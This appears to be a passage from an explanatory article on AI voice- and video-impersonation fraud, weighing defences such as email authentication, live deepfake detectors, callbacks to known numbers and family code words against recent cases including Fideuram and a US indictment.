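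Since February 2024, Google has required SPF, DKIM and DMARC authentication from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. The rule covers newsletters and large spam campaigns, but someone emailing a few accounts departments stays far below the threshold.

These checks confirm the sender's domain but not the honesty of its owner. A fraudster who registers an address resembling a law firm's can sign mail from it correctly, and mail sent from a hacked account will also pass. Il Post does not specify what kind of address the Fideuram emails came from. Sender checks could have exposed a forged copy of the law firm's real address, but they would probably have passed mail from a similar address or a stolen account.

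The name on the false Rubio account shows that people can mistake an unchecked label for a checked one. The name looked like a State Department email address, but ASIS International, an association for security professionals, cites an NBC News report that no such working address existed. The impostor had typed it into Signal as a nickname, so no mail service ever checked it.

### Detectors that listen to calls

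Several companies sell detectors for live conversations, including Pindrop for call centres and Reality Defender for video meetings. A vendor's own accuracy figure is fairly weak evidence, because the vendor chooses the test recordings and the threshold. Independent results for live calls are much harder to find, and the tests by The New York Times and by Chandra and colleagues used recordings.

A live detector has a harder task than one that examines a file. It has to reach a verdict within seconds, from sound that the network has compressed, and it usually has to keep checking because an impostor may join late. Repeated checks add up to more false alarms. Suppose that a detector tests every ten seconds of speech and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of genuine segments. In a ten-minute call it makes 60 tests, and if its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

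1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%

Errors on one voice tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a company with thousands of genuine calls a day could still get many false alarms. Some callers also use AI openly, to remove background noise or translate their speech, and a detector may flag them too.

A detector's alarm could still be useful if it only triggered another check. A finance department might accept a few unnecessary phone calls a week to catch one fake executive. But treating the absence of an alarm as approval would be dangerous, because an employee with doubts, like the one at Arup, might then dismiss them more easily.

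### Calling back

Officials and banks usually advise people to check a suspicious call by making a separate call, so nobody has to judge the voice. In December 2024 the FBI advised people who get a suspicious call to hang up, look up the organisation's number themselves and call it. Customers of most large British banks can dial 159, a shared number that connects them to their own bank.

Calling someone back on a known number authenticates the person, much as a manifest authenticates a file. The number serves as the trusted certificate, so the check depends on whether it belongs to the right person and whether the victim obtained it independently. Calling back works equally well against a cloned voice, a human mimic and a hacked email account, and it needs no cooperation from the makers of AI generators.

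The source of the number matters a great deal. In the scheme US prosecutors describe, the fake chief executive sent employees to a fake lawyer, so an employee seeking confirmation could get it from a second impostor. Heaton, a technology consultant, argues that these frauds worked because companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment, and that the second voice was meant to stop anyone checking. One of the accused also had a script that included language to keep employees from discussing the calls with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

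Companies can make this pressure less effective by requiring a callback for every large payment to a new account, whoever asks for it, because employees can then check a request without accusing the boss of being an impostor. But the call has to reach the person who supposedly started the request. If Fideuram's finance director had called the chairman, he would have confirmed the payment in good faith. Only a call to Intesa's chief executive or the real lawyer would have exposed the fraud.

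The Justice Department alleges that managers at a telecommunications company's American subsidiary kept a former employee on the payroll and collected the salary. When human resources staff in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, the managers recruited somebody to impersonate the employee. The staff then asked for a video call, and the impostor allegedly used an AI program to show the employee's face in place of their own. Meeting in person, or calling a number recorded before the employee left, would have been a better check than the video call.

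In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a marketing professor recommends that families agree on a secret word. The word lets a parent check the caller's identity during the call, which is valuable when the parent believes a child is in danger and may be afraid to hang up. However, a frightened person may forget to ask for it, and the family needs a new word once a stranger has heard the old one.

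When these checks fail, a quick alert can still recover some of the money. According to Il Post, a receiving bank may be able to block a transfer while the money is still in the account, and a Chinese bank immediately returned €40 million to Fideuram. The Italian businessman Massimo Moratti also recovered the nearly €1 million he sent in 2025 after fraudsters imitated a minister's voice, according to Reuters. Recovery becomes less likely once the recipients convert the money into cryptocurrency, as they did with the rest of Fideuram's money.

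### What case reports leave out

Newspapers report frauds that involve a large loss or a famous name. A company that loses a smaller sum may keep quiet, and an employee who ignores a strange call from the boss rarely makes the news. News reports therefore can't show how common these frauds are or how often a particular check stops them.

The use of AI is often an assumption too. Reuters attributes its account of the cloned voice at Fideuram to two unnamed sources, and the bank declined to comment. Bot Mutiny notes that the Justice Department calls the technology in the $129 million case "super intelligence" but does not name the tools. In October, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) likewise relied on a police statement. These accounts may well be right, but a skilled mimic on a bad phone line could lead a victim to make the same complaint. Fraudsters rarely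 leave a recording for independent experts to examine, and victims have some reason to prefer the explanation that sophisticated technology fooled them.

The American indictment gives a rough idea of how much the reported cases leave out. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group targeted thousands of companies. Prosecutors list losses for six victims totalling about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million each. At that average, about 24 victims would account for the whole $129 million. The true number may be several times higher if prosecutors listed the largest losses, but most of the targeted companies apparently didn't pay. Their experience would be the best evidence of which defences work, because some may have called back, while others may never have opened the email.
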